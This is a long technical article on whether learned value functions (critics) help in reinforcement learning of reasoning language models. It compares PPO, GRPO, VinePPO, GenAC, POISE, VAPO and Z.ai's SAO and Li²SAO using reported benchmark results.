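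DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ but came close to it at $\lambda = 1$. DeepSeek concluded that a well-tuned PPO could match GRPO but wasn't worth the extra resources.

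The comparison covers one fairly small model and one set of problems, so it is weak evidence of how a critic would have performed in DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter run. It also covers only two values of $\lambda$ and leaves out VC-PPO's use of a different value for each of the two networks. But its results, like those from ByteDance and StepFun, indicate that the default setting was a large part of PPO's problem.

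Setting $\lambda = 1$ fixed PPO but removed much of the reason for having a critic, because the critic then supplies only a baseline, as the group average does in GRPO. Unlike the group average, the critic's baseline changes within an attempt. This reduces noise, and it is the main benefit of training a second model. The incorrect total of 53 still gets positive credit whenever the policy later corrects it.

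### What a critic costs

DeepSeek objected to the memory and computation that a second model of similar size requires, and to the extra runs needed to tune $\lambda$. Memory is a problem because, according to Lambert's textbook, PPO needs four models when training from human feedback: the policy, a frozen reference copy, a reward model and the critic. A program that checks answers can replace the reward model, and GRPO also removes the critic, leaving only the policy and the reference copy.

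The critic needs more memory and compute than the reference copy because it also trains, and the optimizer has to store extra numbers for each of its parameters. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for a critic with 7 billion parameters at 112 gigabytes, which doubles the GPU memory needed for training. At the same 16 bytes per parameter, a critic as large as DeepSeek's main model would need about 10.7 terabytes. The critic also has to process every rollout to make its predictions, and again to learn from the result.

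GRPO saves this memory but needs several attempts at every problem to calculate its baseline. Lambert notes that it often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO. Generating those samples takes a lot of compute when each one is tens of thousands of tokens long, so which method is more efficient depends on the task and the hardware. However, Hu and colleagues sampled 64 responses per problem with PPO, as many as *DeepSeekMath* did with GRPO.

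A third option is to estimate each step's advantage from sampled completions instead of a critic. VinePPO, a method from Kazemnejad and colleagues, samples nine completions of each partial solution. Each round of training took up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about two-thirds of the time PPO took for the larger model and one-third for the smaller.

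The two methods differed only in how they estimated values, so the result suggests that detailed credit assignment is useful and that PPO's critic estimated values poorly. But the models wrote short solutions, and generating the completions would take far more compute for long attempts, as it does for Monte Carlo labels.

### How GRPO spread

*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO in February 2024, had already argued against using a critic. A critic takes extra memory and compute, and it is hard to train one to be accurate at every token when only the last token is rewarded. The paper also argued that comparing responses to the same question suits reward models, which usually learn from such comparisons. Training with GRPO raised its 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K.

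DeepSeek then used GRPO for its general models V2 and V3, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) again cites the size of the critic. DeepSeek also used GRPO to train R1-Zero and R1, starting from V3's base model. By then the company had an established method that didn't need a critic, and its model was so much larger that training a critic would have taken especially large amounts of compute.

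Lambert describes several other projects that returned to variants of REINFORCE because they were simpler than PPO and needed fewer GPUs, and says that GRPO became particularly popular for reasoning. He also notes that developers can tune many of these algorithms for a particular task, and that training data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

The move away from critics therefore doesn't show that value functions can't work for long reasoning. DeepSeek did object that success may be inherently hard to predict from a partial response if the model later revises its work, and better settings would not answer that objection. Critics nevertheless returned in VAPO in 2025, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes their use in training GLM-5.2.

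## Can success be predicted from unfinished reasoning?

Better settings stopped PPO from collapsing, but they do not address DeepSeek's more basic objection that the final reward may be hard to predict from a partial response if the model later revises that response. Measurements so far suggest that the expected result can be estimated, but ordinary critics estimate it too coarsely to tell good next steps from bad ones. Critics that reason before predicting do better. Most of this evidence comes from solutions of about a thousand tokens, far shorter than the reasoning DeepSeek had in mind.

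### The revision argument

DeepSeek argues in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that predicting the final reward from partial text is hard, and that long chains of thought make it harder. A model that writes more also reflects and revises more, and may contradict what it wrote earlier. In the running example, a critic scoring the text up to "So the answer is 33 + 20 = 53" can't predict whether the policy will later correct the total. The same text precedes a reward of 1 in some rollouts and 0 in others.

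DeepSeek had some experience to support this view, since its attempt at Monte Carlo tree search failed partly because it could not train an accurate value model. But it published no measurement of how well a critic predicts the results of long reasoning.

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel put the objection to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, in November 2025. Sutskever replied that it showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He said that learning such a function might be difficult but was not beyond deep learning. He expected developers to use value functions in the future if they weren't already doing so.

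His example was a model that takes a thousand steps on one approach to a problem and then concludes that the approach is unpromising. With a value function, training could discourage choosing that approach as soon as the model reached this conclusion, without waiting for a final answer. A critic trained on many such failures could also lower its prediction when the model first chose the approach. With such a critic, the value would fall from 0.70 to 0.30 when the policy planned to list all 53 integers divisible by neither 3 nor 5, before it had listed any.

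Sutskever also limited his claim, saying that value functions would make reinforcement learning more efficient but that anything they can do is possible without them, only more slowly. This fits the earlier result that GRPO's uniform credit points in the right direction on average. His reply is a prediction based on deep learning's general record, and he cited no experiment on critics.

### Uncertain outcomes and predictable averages

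DeepSeek's argument moves from the claim that the outcome is uncertain to the claim that a critic can't predict it. But a critic doesn't need to predict the outcome of a particular attempt. It needs to estimate the average outcome of all the attempts that the policy might continue from that text. If $V$ is the true value and $v$ is the critic's prediction, the expected squared error against a reward of 0 or 1 is

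$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-v)^2\right] = V(1-V) + (V-v)^2$$

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, and no critic can reduce it. The second is the critic's error. After the false total of 53, the true value is 0.45, so even a perfect critic has an expected squared error of about 0.25. A critic that predicts 0.90 adds another 0.20. Frequent revision can make the first term large without making the second large.

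However, revision makes the value harder to learn. The critic trains on individual outcomes, and an outcome that could easily have gone the other way gives little information about the average. The value also depends on how reliably this policy notices this kind of mistake, which may not be clear from the text.

A policy that revises well also makes the differences in value between steps smaller. Suppose the policy corrects the false total so often that the value falls only from 0.80 before it to 0.78 after it. Reducing the sampling noise to the size of that difference would take about 830 completions from each point. But mistaking one step for the other would lower the success rate by only two percentage points, so accurate credit would matter less.

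Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well a critic can estimate values. They usually compare the critic's predictions with the success rates of sampled completions.

### Whether accurate values would punish useful mistakes

*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained without a value network. Du and colleagues hypothesize that even an exact value function could discourage useful exploration. Suppose one possible next step leads directly to the answer and another contains an error. An exact value function gives the wrong step a lower value and therefore a negative advantage, so training discourages it. Du and colleagues argue that exploring such steps is useful, because a model that makes a mistake and recovers can learn to work by trial and error. A reward for the final answer instead reinforces the whole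 attempt, including the mistake.

In the rollout that ends at 47, GRPO gives the false total a credit of +0.30 before normalization, while accurate values give it −0.35. Averaged over many rollouts, GRPO also discourages the mistake. Attempts that contain it succeed 45% of the time, so its average credit is 0.45 × 0.30 − 0.55 × 0.70 = −0.25. The average credit for whatever the policy writes at that point is +0.10, so the mistake is 0.35 worse than average under either method. Accurate values also give the correction a credit of +0.50, which directly rewards recovering from the mistake.

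A wrong idea can raise the value if it helps the policy reach the correct answer. Suppose that after counting the multiples of 3 and 5, the policy writes, "Perhaps the answer is just the sum. From 1 to 15 that would give 5 + 3 = 8, but there are only 7." The idea is wrong, but testing it exposes the double counting. The value might rise from 0.80 to 0.90, which would make the advantage positive.

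The argument is stronger as a warning that a value measures only how well the current policy would do on the current problem. Early in training, a policy that rarely recovers from mistakes gets low values for nearly all detours. Training may then remove the detours before the policy has learned to benefit from them. The average GRPO update has the same limitation, but noise in individual updates will sometimes reinforce a lucky recovery. It is unclear whether this helps enough to outweigh the disadvantages of noisy credit.

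Hu and colleagues used PPO to train a model that learned to reason at length, so a critic doesn't necessarily prevent this. But they used $\lambda = 1$, which gives positive credit to a mistake whenever the policy recovers from it. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about training that relies on the critic's later predictions.

### How PPO's critic ranks possible next steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested PPO's critic directly when they developed VinePPO. At points within a solution, they compared five possible next steps, using sampled completions to identify the one with the highest value. The critic picked that step only slightly more often than the 20% expected from random choice.

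The same critic did well on a more common measure. Its explained variance, the share of the variation in results that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. Both findings can be true because a critic can score well on this measure just by predicting how hard each problem is for the policy. Suppose values have a standard deviation of 0.35 across problems but only 0.05 across alternative next steps within a problem. A critic that predicts only each problem's average value would then explain 98% of the variance but rank the steps no better than chance.

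Such a critic is still a useful baseline, because it reduces the noise from mixing easy and hard problems. It would be poor at assigning credit to steps at $\lambda = 0$, where a step's credit is the difference between two consecutive predictions and problem difficulty cancels out.

The critic's errors also grew as solutions progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute this to poor generalization. The start of a solution resembles the critic's training data, while later text varies much more. If uncertainty about later revisions were the main problem, errors should have shrunk toward the end, when fewer revisions remain.

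VinePPO's estimates, which come from fresh completions, became more accurate as solutions progressed. They account for revision because each completion includes any corrections the policy makes. Replacing PPO's critic with these better estimates led to higher accuracy on both MATH and GSM8K. For these short solutions, then, the expected result of unfinished reasoning could be estimated from completions, although an ordinary critic failed to learn it.

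### Larger critics and critics that reason

One possible remedy is a larger critic. Shan and colleagues tested this in April 2026 by training critics with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to estimate the values of a fixed policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. These one-pass critics read the text once and output a number. To measure the critics' accuracy, they cut solutions to 1,024 problems into 14,190 partial solutions and sampled 16 completions of each.

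Larger one-pass critics were not reliably better. Critics of all five sizes had similar errors, even though Shan and colleagues tuned the learning rate and amount of training for each size. Results also varied widely across ten runs that differed only in their random seeds.

Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC) uses a critic that writes out its reasoning before it predicts. The critic's prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, and the policy's size and recent average success rate. Its reasoning covers how hard the problem is, how capable the policy seems, and any signs of progress, errors or confusion. The critic then gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10 to get the predicted probability of success. It makes a prediction for each segment of about 120 tokens and writes about 300 tokens of reasoning each time.

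The critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward of $1 - (R - v)^2$, where $R$ is the actual outcome of the attempt and $v$ is the critic's prediction. Like the squared-error loss of an ordinary critic, this reward favors predictions close to the true value.

Critics that reasoned had lower errors than one-pass critics at every size. Their errors also fell steadily as size increased and varied less between runs. The table shows the mean squared error of several models that reason before predicting, with and without information about the policy in the prompt.

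| Critic | With information about the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted only | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

For comparison, always predicting a success rate of 0.29, the average shown in the paper's sample prompt, would give an error of about 0.21 at most. GPT-5 did better than that but much worse than the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. GPT-5 is far better at mathematics than the critic, so its larger error came from not knowing how this policy's attempts usually end. The extra information in the prompt removed only about a fifth of GPT-5's error. Training on real outcomes helped much more, and a critic that skipped the imitation stage still reached an error of 0.056.

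An error of 0.051 is still large for assigning credit to single steps. Even after allowing for noise in the sampled values, it corresponds to a typical mistake of about 0.2 in the predicted probability, while the two correct counts in the running example each change the value by only 0.05.

Ranking depends on differences between predictions, so Shan and colleagues tested it separately. They had the policy generate up to eight possible next segments at a given point and estimated the value of each from 32 completions. The table shows how often each critic gave its highest score to the best segment.

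| Candidates | Random choice | One-pass critic | Critic that reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The critic that reasons was clearly better, but with eight candidates it still missed the best one about two-thirds of the time. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because 32 completions are too few to reliably identify the best of several similar candidates. Many would do little harm, since the critic may have picked a step almost as good.

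The reasoning critic's advantage was larger on unfamiliar problems. On problems from the same source as the training data, its error was 20% lower than the one-pass critic's (0.053 compared with 0.067). It was 39% lower on MATH, 52% lower on the 2024 AIME and 49% lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This matters for reinforcement learning because the policy's output gradually moves away from the text the critic was first trained on.

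These tests provide less evidence about reasoning that backtracks many times, because the fixed policy's solutions averaged about 1,000 tokens, which left little room for the long sequences of attempts and corrections that DeepSeek described. Evidence from longer reasoning is less direct. The one-pass value model that guided Wang and colleagues' search must have predicted something about success, but it made only a few decisions per solution.

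### Training a policy with a critic that reasons

Shan and colleagues then used their critic to train Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics for 200 updates, each using eight responses to each of 128 problems. They continued training the critic alongside the policy. They compared the result with GRPO and VC-PPO, which uses a pretrained one-pass critic. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

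| Method | Main run | Average of three runs | Compute per update, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.22% | 49.96% | 0.6 |
| VC-PPO | 50.39% | 50.85% | 1.0 |
| GenAC | 51.90% | n/a (one run) | 2.1 |

GenAC's lead over the other methods was still growing in the second half of training, but the lead was small, and Shan and colleagues ran GenAC only once. It scored 1.05 points above VC-PPO's average and 0.67 above VC-PPO's best run, while VC-PPO's runs differed from each other by up to 0.84. Almost 90% of the lead over VC-PPO's main run came from two small tests, the 2024 AIME and AMC23. On MATH, the three methods were nearly equal.

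Each method got the same number of updates, but GenAC used about 4.5 times as much compute as GRPO, including the critic's initial training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GRPO would have caught up if given the same compute for more updates or larger groups. Most of GenAC's extra compute comes from running the critic about 33 times per response late in training. Shan and colleagues' formula implies that running it five times per response would reduce GenAC's compute to about 1.2 times PPO's, but they did not test how this would affect accuracy.

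All the runs used $\lambda = 1$, so the critic's predictions served only as baselines. The results are evidence that a more accurate baseline helps. Using changes in the critic's predictions as credit would bring the largest benefit, but the runs didn't test whether the critic is accurate enough for that.

### The complexity argument

Shan and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why one-pass critics might fail. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, has a fixed number of layers, so a one-pass critic performs a fixed number of sequential operations, however long the partial solution is. A critic that writes intermediate text can perform more, because each new token can build on the ones before it.

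In complexity theory, the class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using many simple threshold operations in parallel. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Most researchers believe that P contains problems outside TC⁰, although no one has proved it.

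Earlier theoretical work constructed decision problems in which computing the value function is P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in P. A one-pass transformer of fixed depth can only solve problems in TC⁰, so if TC⁰ is smaller than P, no such transformer can compute those values for inputs of every length. A transformer that writes enough intermediate text can solve every problem in P. The theory therefore predicts that making a one-pass critic larger should help less than letting it reason, which is what Shan and colleagues found.

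However, the proof covers specially constructed decision problems and does not show that the values of partial mathematics solutions are equally hard to compute. It also concerns exact values under the best possible policy. A critic needs only approximate values for the policy it is helping to train, and these may be easier or harder to compute. The partial solution may also contain intermediate results that reduce the computation the critic needs.

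The theory describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so we can't use it to predict how a 14-billion-parameter critic will perform on a 1,000-token solution. The guarantee for reasoning critics holds only if their reasoning gets longer as the problem grows, but GenAC's critic could write at most 1,024 tokens. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this gap between theory and practice.

Their experiments also don't show that sequential reasoning caused the improvement, because the reasoning critic uses more computation per prediction and keeps the language model's original output layer, while a one-pass critic has to learn a new one. The information about the policy is probably not the main cause, since the reasoning critic's error without it was 0.058, still below the one-pass critic's 0.067.

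### Reading success from the policy's internal states

A separate critic may have to learn things that the policy already represents internally. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, tested whether a linear formula could predict success from the policy's activations. Their method, POISE, averages the activations over the last few tokens of the problem and the last few of the reasoning. It combines these averages with three measures of the policy's uncertainty about its next token. The policy computes all of this anyway, so the predictions take almost no extra computation.

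POISE predicts how often the policy solves the problem as a whole. Choi and colleagues compared it with separate critics as large as the policies, using five datasets and four policies of 1.5 to 120 billion parameters. POISE had a lower error in 16 of the 20 combinations of policy and dataset, and its predictions correlated better with real success rates in 18. With Qwen3-4B on a set of competition mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.87 for POISE and 0.68 for the critic.

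This comparison favored POISE because the critic read only the problem, while POISE also used a finished attempt. In a test of each input separately, activations from the problem gave a correlation of 0.57, and those from the end of the reasoning gave 0.82. Much of the useful information therefore appeared only after the policy had worked on the problem.

A baseline must not depend on the attempt it helps to judge, so POISE samples two attempts at each problem and uses each finished attempt to predict the baseline for the other. When Choi and colleagues let each attempt supply its own baseline, accuracy on seven mathematics tests fell from 50.1% to 40.7%.

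They also trained policies on problems from six domains and tested them on 17 benchmarks. In this table, DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and PPO used a token-level critic with $\lambda = 1$.

| Policy | DAPO | PPO | POISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.75% | 57.24% | 58.10% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 47.96% | 49.33% | 49.92% |

One prediction for the whole problem thus worked slightly better than a separate prediction at every token. This could mean that predictions within an attempt add little at $\lambda = 1$, or that PPO's critic was inaccurate. With the same number of rollouts, PPO sampled one attempt per problem, POISE two and DAPO eight, so PPO and POISE covered more problems in each update. Choi and colleagues found that covering more problems reduces noise, which may explain part of PPO and POISE's lead over DAPO.

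None of these experiments tests prediction from unfinished reasoning. POISE reads the end of a complete attempt and predicts how other attempts at the same problem will turn out. It shows that the policy's activations contain a lot of information about how hard the problem is for that policy, but not that the activations after the false total of 53 would reveal whether the policy is about to correct it.

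Choi and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, who identified neurons whose activity predicts the value of a partial response and others that track errors in that prediction at each step. So far, researchers have used those signals only after training. Choi and colleagues leave applying POISE to individual tokens for future work.

### Predicting success before reasoning begins

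Zhang and colleagues designed $V_0$ to avoid retraining a critic as the policy changes. It uses a list of the policy's earlier results to predict success before any reasoning begins.

*$V_{0.5}$* (2026), a follow-up paper, describes how $V_0$ works. A language model turns each problem into a vector representing its meaning, and a small adapter compresses the vector. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables of examples, then compares the new problem with the ones on the list and estimates the probability of success. When the policy improves, the list changes but $V_0$'s parameters do not. *$V_{0.5}$* uses these estimates to train with few rollouts per problem, and reports smaller and steadier updates than with GRPO.

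$V_0$'s success suggests that past results can reveal a policy's ability, information that GPT-5 lacked when it tried to predict values. But a prediction made before the first token can't distinguish between steps. In the running example, $V_0$ could estimate the starting value of 0.70, which GRPO gets from its group mean, but not the value of 0.45 after the false total. Zhang and colleagues plan to extend the method to individual tokens. A record of which problems the policy solves may not be enough for that, because the value after a mistake depends on how often the policy corrects such mistakes.

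## Large training runs that use a value function

Most experiments on critics (learned value functions) use small models and short solutions, but two companies have used critics in larger runs. ByteDance used one to train a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, and Z.ai used one to train GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model for long agent tasks. Critics usually did better in the published comparisons, although other parts of the training also differed. The case for critics is strongest in long agent tasks, where the group averages that replaced them are hard to compute.

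### VAPO against critic-free training

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan et al., 2025) makes seven changes to PPO. Two come from VC-PPO: pretraining the critic and using separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. A third makes the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the length of the response. The other four don't concern the critic. VAPO lets the probability of a token rise by up to 28% per update instead of 20%, gives equal weight to every token rather than to every response, and adds some direct imitation of correct attempts. It also samples 16 attempts at each of 512 problems instead of one attempt at each of 8,192.

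The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME. All the methods started from Qwen2.5-32B, and DAPO is the GRPO variant mentioned earlier.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO with default settings | 5% |
| GRPO (DeepSeek's run) | 47% |
| DAPO | 50% |
| VAPO | 60% |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11% |
| VAPO without separate values of $\lambda$ | 33% |
| VAPO without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45% |
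| VAPO without the higher limit on increases | 46% |
| VAPO without equal token weights | 53% |
| VAPO without imitation of correct attempts | 54% |
| VAPO with one attempt per problem | 55% |

VAPO matched DAPO's score in 60% as many updates, and three separate runs all peaked at 60% or 61%. However, no test removed only the critic. The closest comparison is between DAPO and VAPO without imitation, because DAPO already has the higher limit, equal token weights and several attempts per problem. Without imitation, VAPO leads DAPO by 4 points instead of 10. This is only a rough estimate of what the critic contributed, because DAPO also replaces groups in which every attempt gets the same reward.

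Removing any one of the three changes to the critic or its use made VAPO score lower than DAPO, which has no critic, so a poorly trained critic can be worse than none.

The length-dependent setting is

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

where $l$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\alpha$ is 0.05. This gives 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The real outcome's influence then fades over a fixed share of the response instead of a fixed number of tokens. Halfway through a long response, the outcome has a weight of about $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005, whatever the length. Changes in the critic's predictions therefore determine nearly all the credit in the first half.

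This makes VAPO different from GenAC and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which set $\lambda = 1$ and so used their critics only as baselines. VAPO outperformed Open-Reasoner-Zero, which only roughly matched DeepSeek's GRPO run. This is evidence that a pretrained critic's predictions can guide credit assignment within long reasoning, but it is indirect because VAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero also trained their policies differently.

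### Why long agent tasks favor a critic

Averaging the rewards from several attempts is easy on a mathematics problem, because every attempt starts from the same text and ends with one answer. It is harder on agent tasks, partly because some attempts take far longer than others. If training waits for a whole batch to finish, many processors sit idle. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids this by training on finished attempts while the policy generates new ones.

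GRPO still has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to fix a bug, and seven finish in ten minutes while the eighth takes two hours. The seven can't be used until the eighth ends, and by then the policy has changed. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay in experiments at the Chinese retailer JD.com. GRPO trained on more outdated attempts than methods that used one attempt per problem. When one run switched from groups to single attempts, the delay dropped sharply.

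Long attempts may also have to be split into pieces. If an agent replaces its earlier work with a summary when its context window fills up, its next piece starts from that summary. Another attempt at the same task will have a different summary, and perhaps a different number of pieces. The group's average reward estimates the chance of success from the original prompt, so it is a poor baseline for a piece that starts partway through the work. A critic can estimate the chance of success from whatever text the piece starts with.

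Sometimes a model has only one attempt to learn from. Hou and colleagues give the example of a system that learns while in use and gets feedback on a single response to each request. Even when groups are possible, Bai and colleagues report that groups on software engineering tasks often contain only successes or only failures, so they give GRPO no training signal. With a critic that predicts a 10% chance of success, a single success would get an advantage of +0.90 and a single failure −0.10.

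### Z.ai's switch to a critic for GLM-5.2

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.2 on June 17, 2026, according to its announcement, *GLM-5.2* (2026). The model can work with up to one million tokens of text. The Decoder reports in *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* that the model is intended for coding jobs that last hours and involve thousands of steps.

Z.ai had trained earlier GLM models with GRPO. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article, explains that GLM-5.2's tasks were so long that the team divided attempts into pieces, which made averaging difficult. The team therefore switched to PPO with a critic. This practical reason for the switch does not imply that Z.ai had found token-level credit to be more accurate.

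The switch used a method called Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO). Hou and colleagues, whose two lead researchers were interns at Z.ai, say the company used SAO in GLM-5.2's agent training. They report no comparison of GLM-5.2 trained with and without a critic. Their experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token.

Z.ai also used SAO to train its next model, GLM-5.3, and split long attempts into compacted segments, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* from DeepLearning.AI. SiliconANGLE reports that Z.ai built the training system on SAO and that some exercises took days to complete. This reuse suggests that SAO works in production, but it isn't evidence of how much the critic contributed.

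### How SAO works

SAO samples one attempt per problem and trains on it as soon as it finishes. With only one attempt, there is no group average to use as a baseline, so the baseline has to come from the critic. An inaccurate critic would make the updates very noisy, and most of SAO's design is meant to prevent this.

The critic is pretrained on a large collection of attempts before it helps train the policy. Hou and colleagues found that a critic without this pretraining was a major bottleneck. Bai and colleagues report that Z.ai has not released the pretrained critic or the process for making it.

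The critic trains twice on each batch and the policy trains once, which helps the critic keep up as the policy changes.

SAO trains the critic but freezes its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. In early experiments, the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, mainly because of these layers. SAO freezes them on the assumption that the language model has already learned which parts of the text are relevant.

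**Advantages that skip tool output.** An agent's record alternates between text the policy wrote and text from its tools. SAO computes advantages only for the policy's tokens. It connects the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(a_{i+1,0}) - V(a_{i,N})$$

Here $a_{i,N}$ is the last token of action $i$, $a_{i+1,0}$ is the first token of the next action, and $r$ is any reward received between them. If an agent runs tests and gets back a 5,000-token log, ordinary GAE would pass credit back through the log and reduce it at every token. SAO instead passes credit back across the log in a single step.

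Hou and colleagues say that this filters out the randomness of the tool's response. It removes the noise from predictions inside the log, but Bai and colleagues show that the randomness of the result remains. The last token of the command contributes +0.30 if the tests pass and the critic's prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.80, but −0.30 if they fail and the prediction falls to 0.20. These differences average out only over many attempts.

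SAO also uses VAPO's formula for $\lambda$, but with $\alpha = 1.5$ instead of 0.05. This gives the real outcome a weight of about 0.51 at the first token, compared with almost zero in VAPO, so SAO depends less on the critic's later predictions. In both methods, $\lambda$ depends on the attempt's final length, and so on the policy's later actions. Bai and colleagues point out that the usual proof of unbiased updates therefore doesn't automatically apply, even with an exact critic.

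SAO's remaining change deals with attempts written by an older version of the policy. It divides each token's current probability by its probability when the policy wrote it, and ignores the token if the ratio falls outside a fixed range, which was 0.7 to 6 in the mathematics experiments. PPO's ordinary limit, by contrast, ignores large changes only in the direction that the advantage favors.

### What SAO's critic contributed

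Hou and colleagues trained one model to solve mathematics problems with Python and another to repair software. SWE-Bench Verified contains 500 real software issues, and BeyondAIME is a set of hard competition-style problems. GRPO and SAO used the same rule for ignoring outdated tokens, so that rule does not explain any difference between their results.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-Bench Verified |
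|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% | 23.0% |
| GRPO with SAO's token rule | 93.5% | 70.8% | 27.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 29.8% |
| SAO with one critic update | 95.0% | 69.8% | n/a |
| SAO with all critic layers trained | 90.6% | 74.5% | n/a |
| Running average instead of a critic | 79.8% | 55.3% | n/a |

SAO also led by about 4 points on two other mathematics tests. The two methods performed similarly for about the first 400 updates, then diverged. On SWE-Bench Verified, the 2.8-point lead amounts to 14 tasks, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points from sampling alone.

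GRPO and VAPO both trained stably with the token rule. Without it, GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates and VAPO after about 90, so VAPO's critic was not enough by itself to keep asynchronous training stable on outdated data.

The rest of SAO's lead can't be attributed to the critic alone. Each SAO batch contained one attempt at each of 128 problems, while each GRPO batch contained eight attempts at each of 16. Choi and colleagues found that covering more problems can reduce noise. SAO's attempts were also more recent. The critic makes this sampling possible, so some of its benefit may come from the sampling rather than from better credit assignment within each attempt. VAPO, which was not built for single attempts, did better with 16 attempts per problem than with one.

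Removing the critic without an adequate replacement hurts performance, as the running-average version shows. Its baseline for each problem was the average of the last eight rewards on that problem. Its AIME score was no better than before reinforcement learning, and its BeyondAIME score rose by only 2 points. Because the model makes only one attempt each time a problem comes up, the last eight rewards include some from much earlier in training, so the average lags behind the improving policy. The critic may outperform this baseline mostly because it better estimates each problem's current difficulty.

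A separate test compared assigning credit to each token with assigning it to whole turns. After 400 updates, the model trained with token-level values scored 89.8% on AIME 2025. When all tokens in a turn shared the same advantage, the score was 87.3% using the critic's prediction at the turn's last token and 85.8% using its average prediction across the turn. On BeyondAIME, the three versions scored 66.8%, 62.8% and 60.5%, respectively. This is more direct evidence that assigning credit within a turn helps, because all three versions used a critic and one attempt per problem.

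Hou and colleagues also simulated learning from users whose preferences change. A language model judged each piece of writing for quality and style, and the preferred style changed twice during training, from cute to melodramatic to classical. SAO adapted faster than a method that used the average of the last 128 rewards, which still reflected the old preference after each change. They could not test GRPO because it needs several responses per prompt and this setting had only one. The comparison supports using a critic in this setting, but an average over all prompts is a weak alternative.

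### Starting without a pretrained critic

Few developers can copy SAO exactly, because its pretrained critic is not public. Bai and colleagues tested a version whose critic started as a copy of the policy and received only ten preparatory updates. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same mathematics problems in two settings. In one, the model wrote a single solution, and in the other, it had up to 16 turns and a Python interpreter.

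When policy training began, the critic's predictions were less accurate than a constant guess of the average result. Its explained variance was about −3 without tools and −5 with them, and it did not reach zero until about update 30 without tools and 36 with them.

Their improved method, Li²SAO, begins with groups of eight attempts. The policy trains on GRPO's advantages while the critic learns to predict each attempt's reward minus its group's average. On the divisibility problem from earlier, where 70% of attempts succeed, the critic's targets would be +0.30 for a success and −0.70 for a failure instead of 1 and 0. The critic can't reduce its error by learning that the problem is easy, so it has to learn what separates good attempts from bad ones.

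The critic ignores text that successful and failed attempts share, and an additional loss trains it to rank successes above failures. The system switches permanently to single attempts once the critic predicts the group-adjusted rewards well enough and ranks more than 65% of mixed pairs correctly. In the two main runs, the switch happened at updates 142 and 137.

The table shows average accuracy on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME, and the hours needed for 500 updates on eight GPUs. The GRPO times are for the faster of two ways to divide the GPUs between generating and training.

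| Method | No tools, update 100 | No tools, update 500 | Hours | Python, update 100 | Python, update 500 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1% | 63.6% | 36.4 | 51.4% | 61.8% | 39.6 |
| SAO without critic pretraining | 25.2% | 61.9% | 31.8 | 45.4% | 63.2% | 35.5 |
| Li²SAO | 42.5% | 67.0% | 28.9 | 52.2% | 64.6% | 33.1 |

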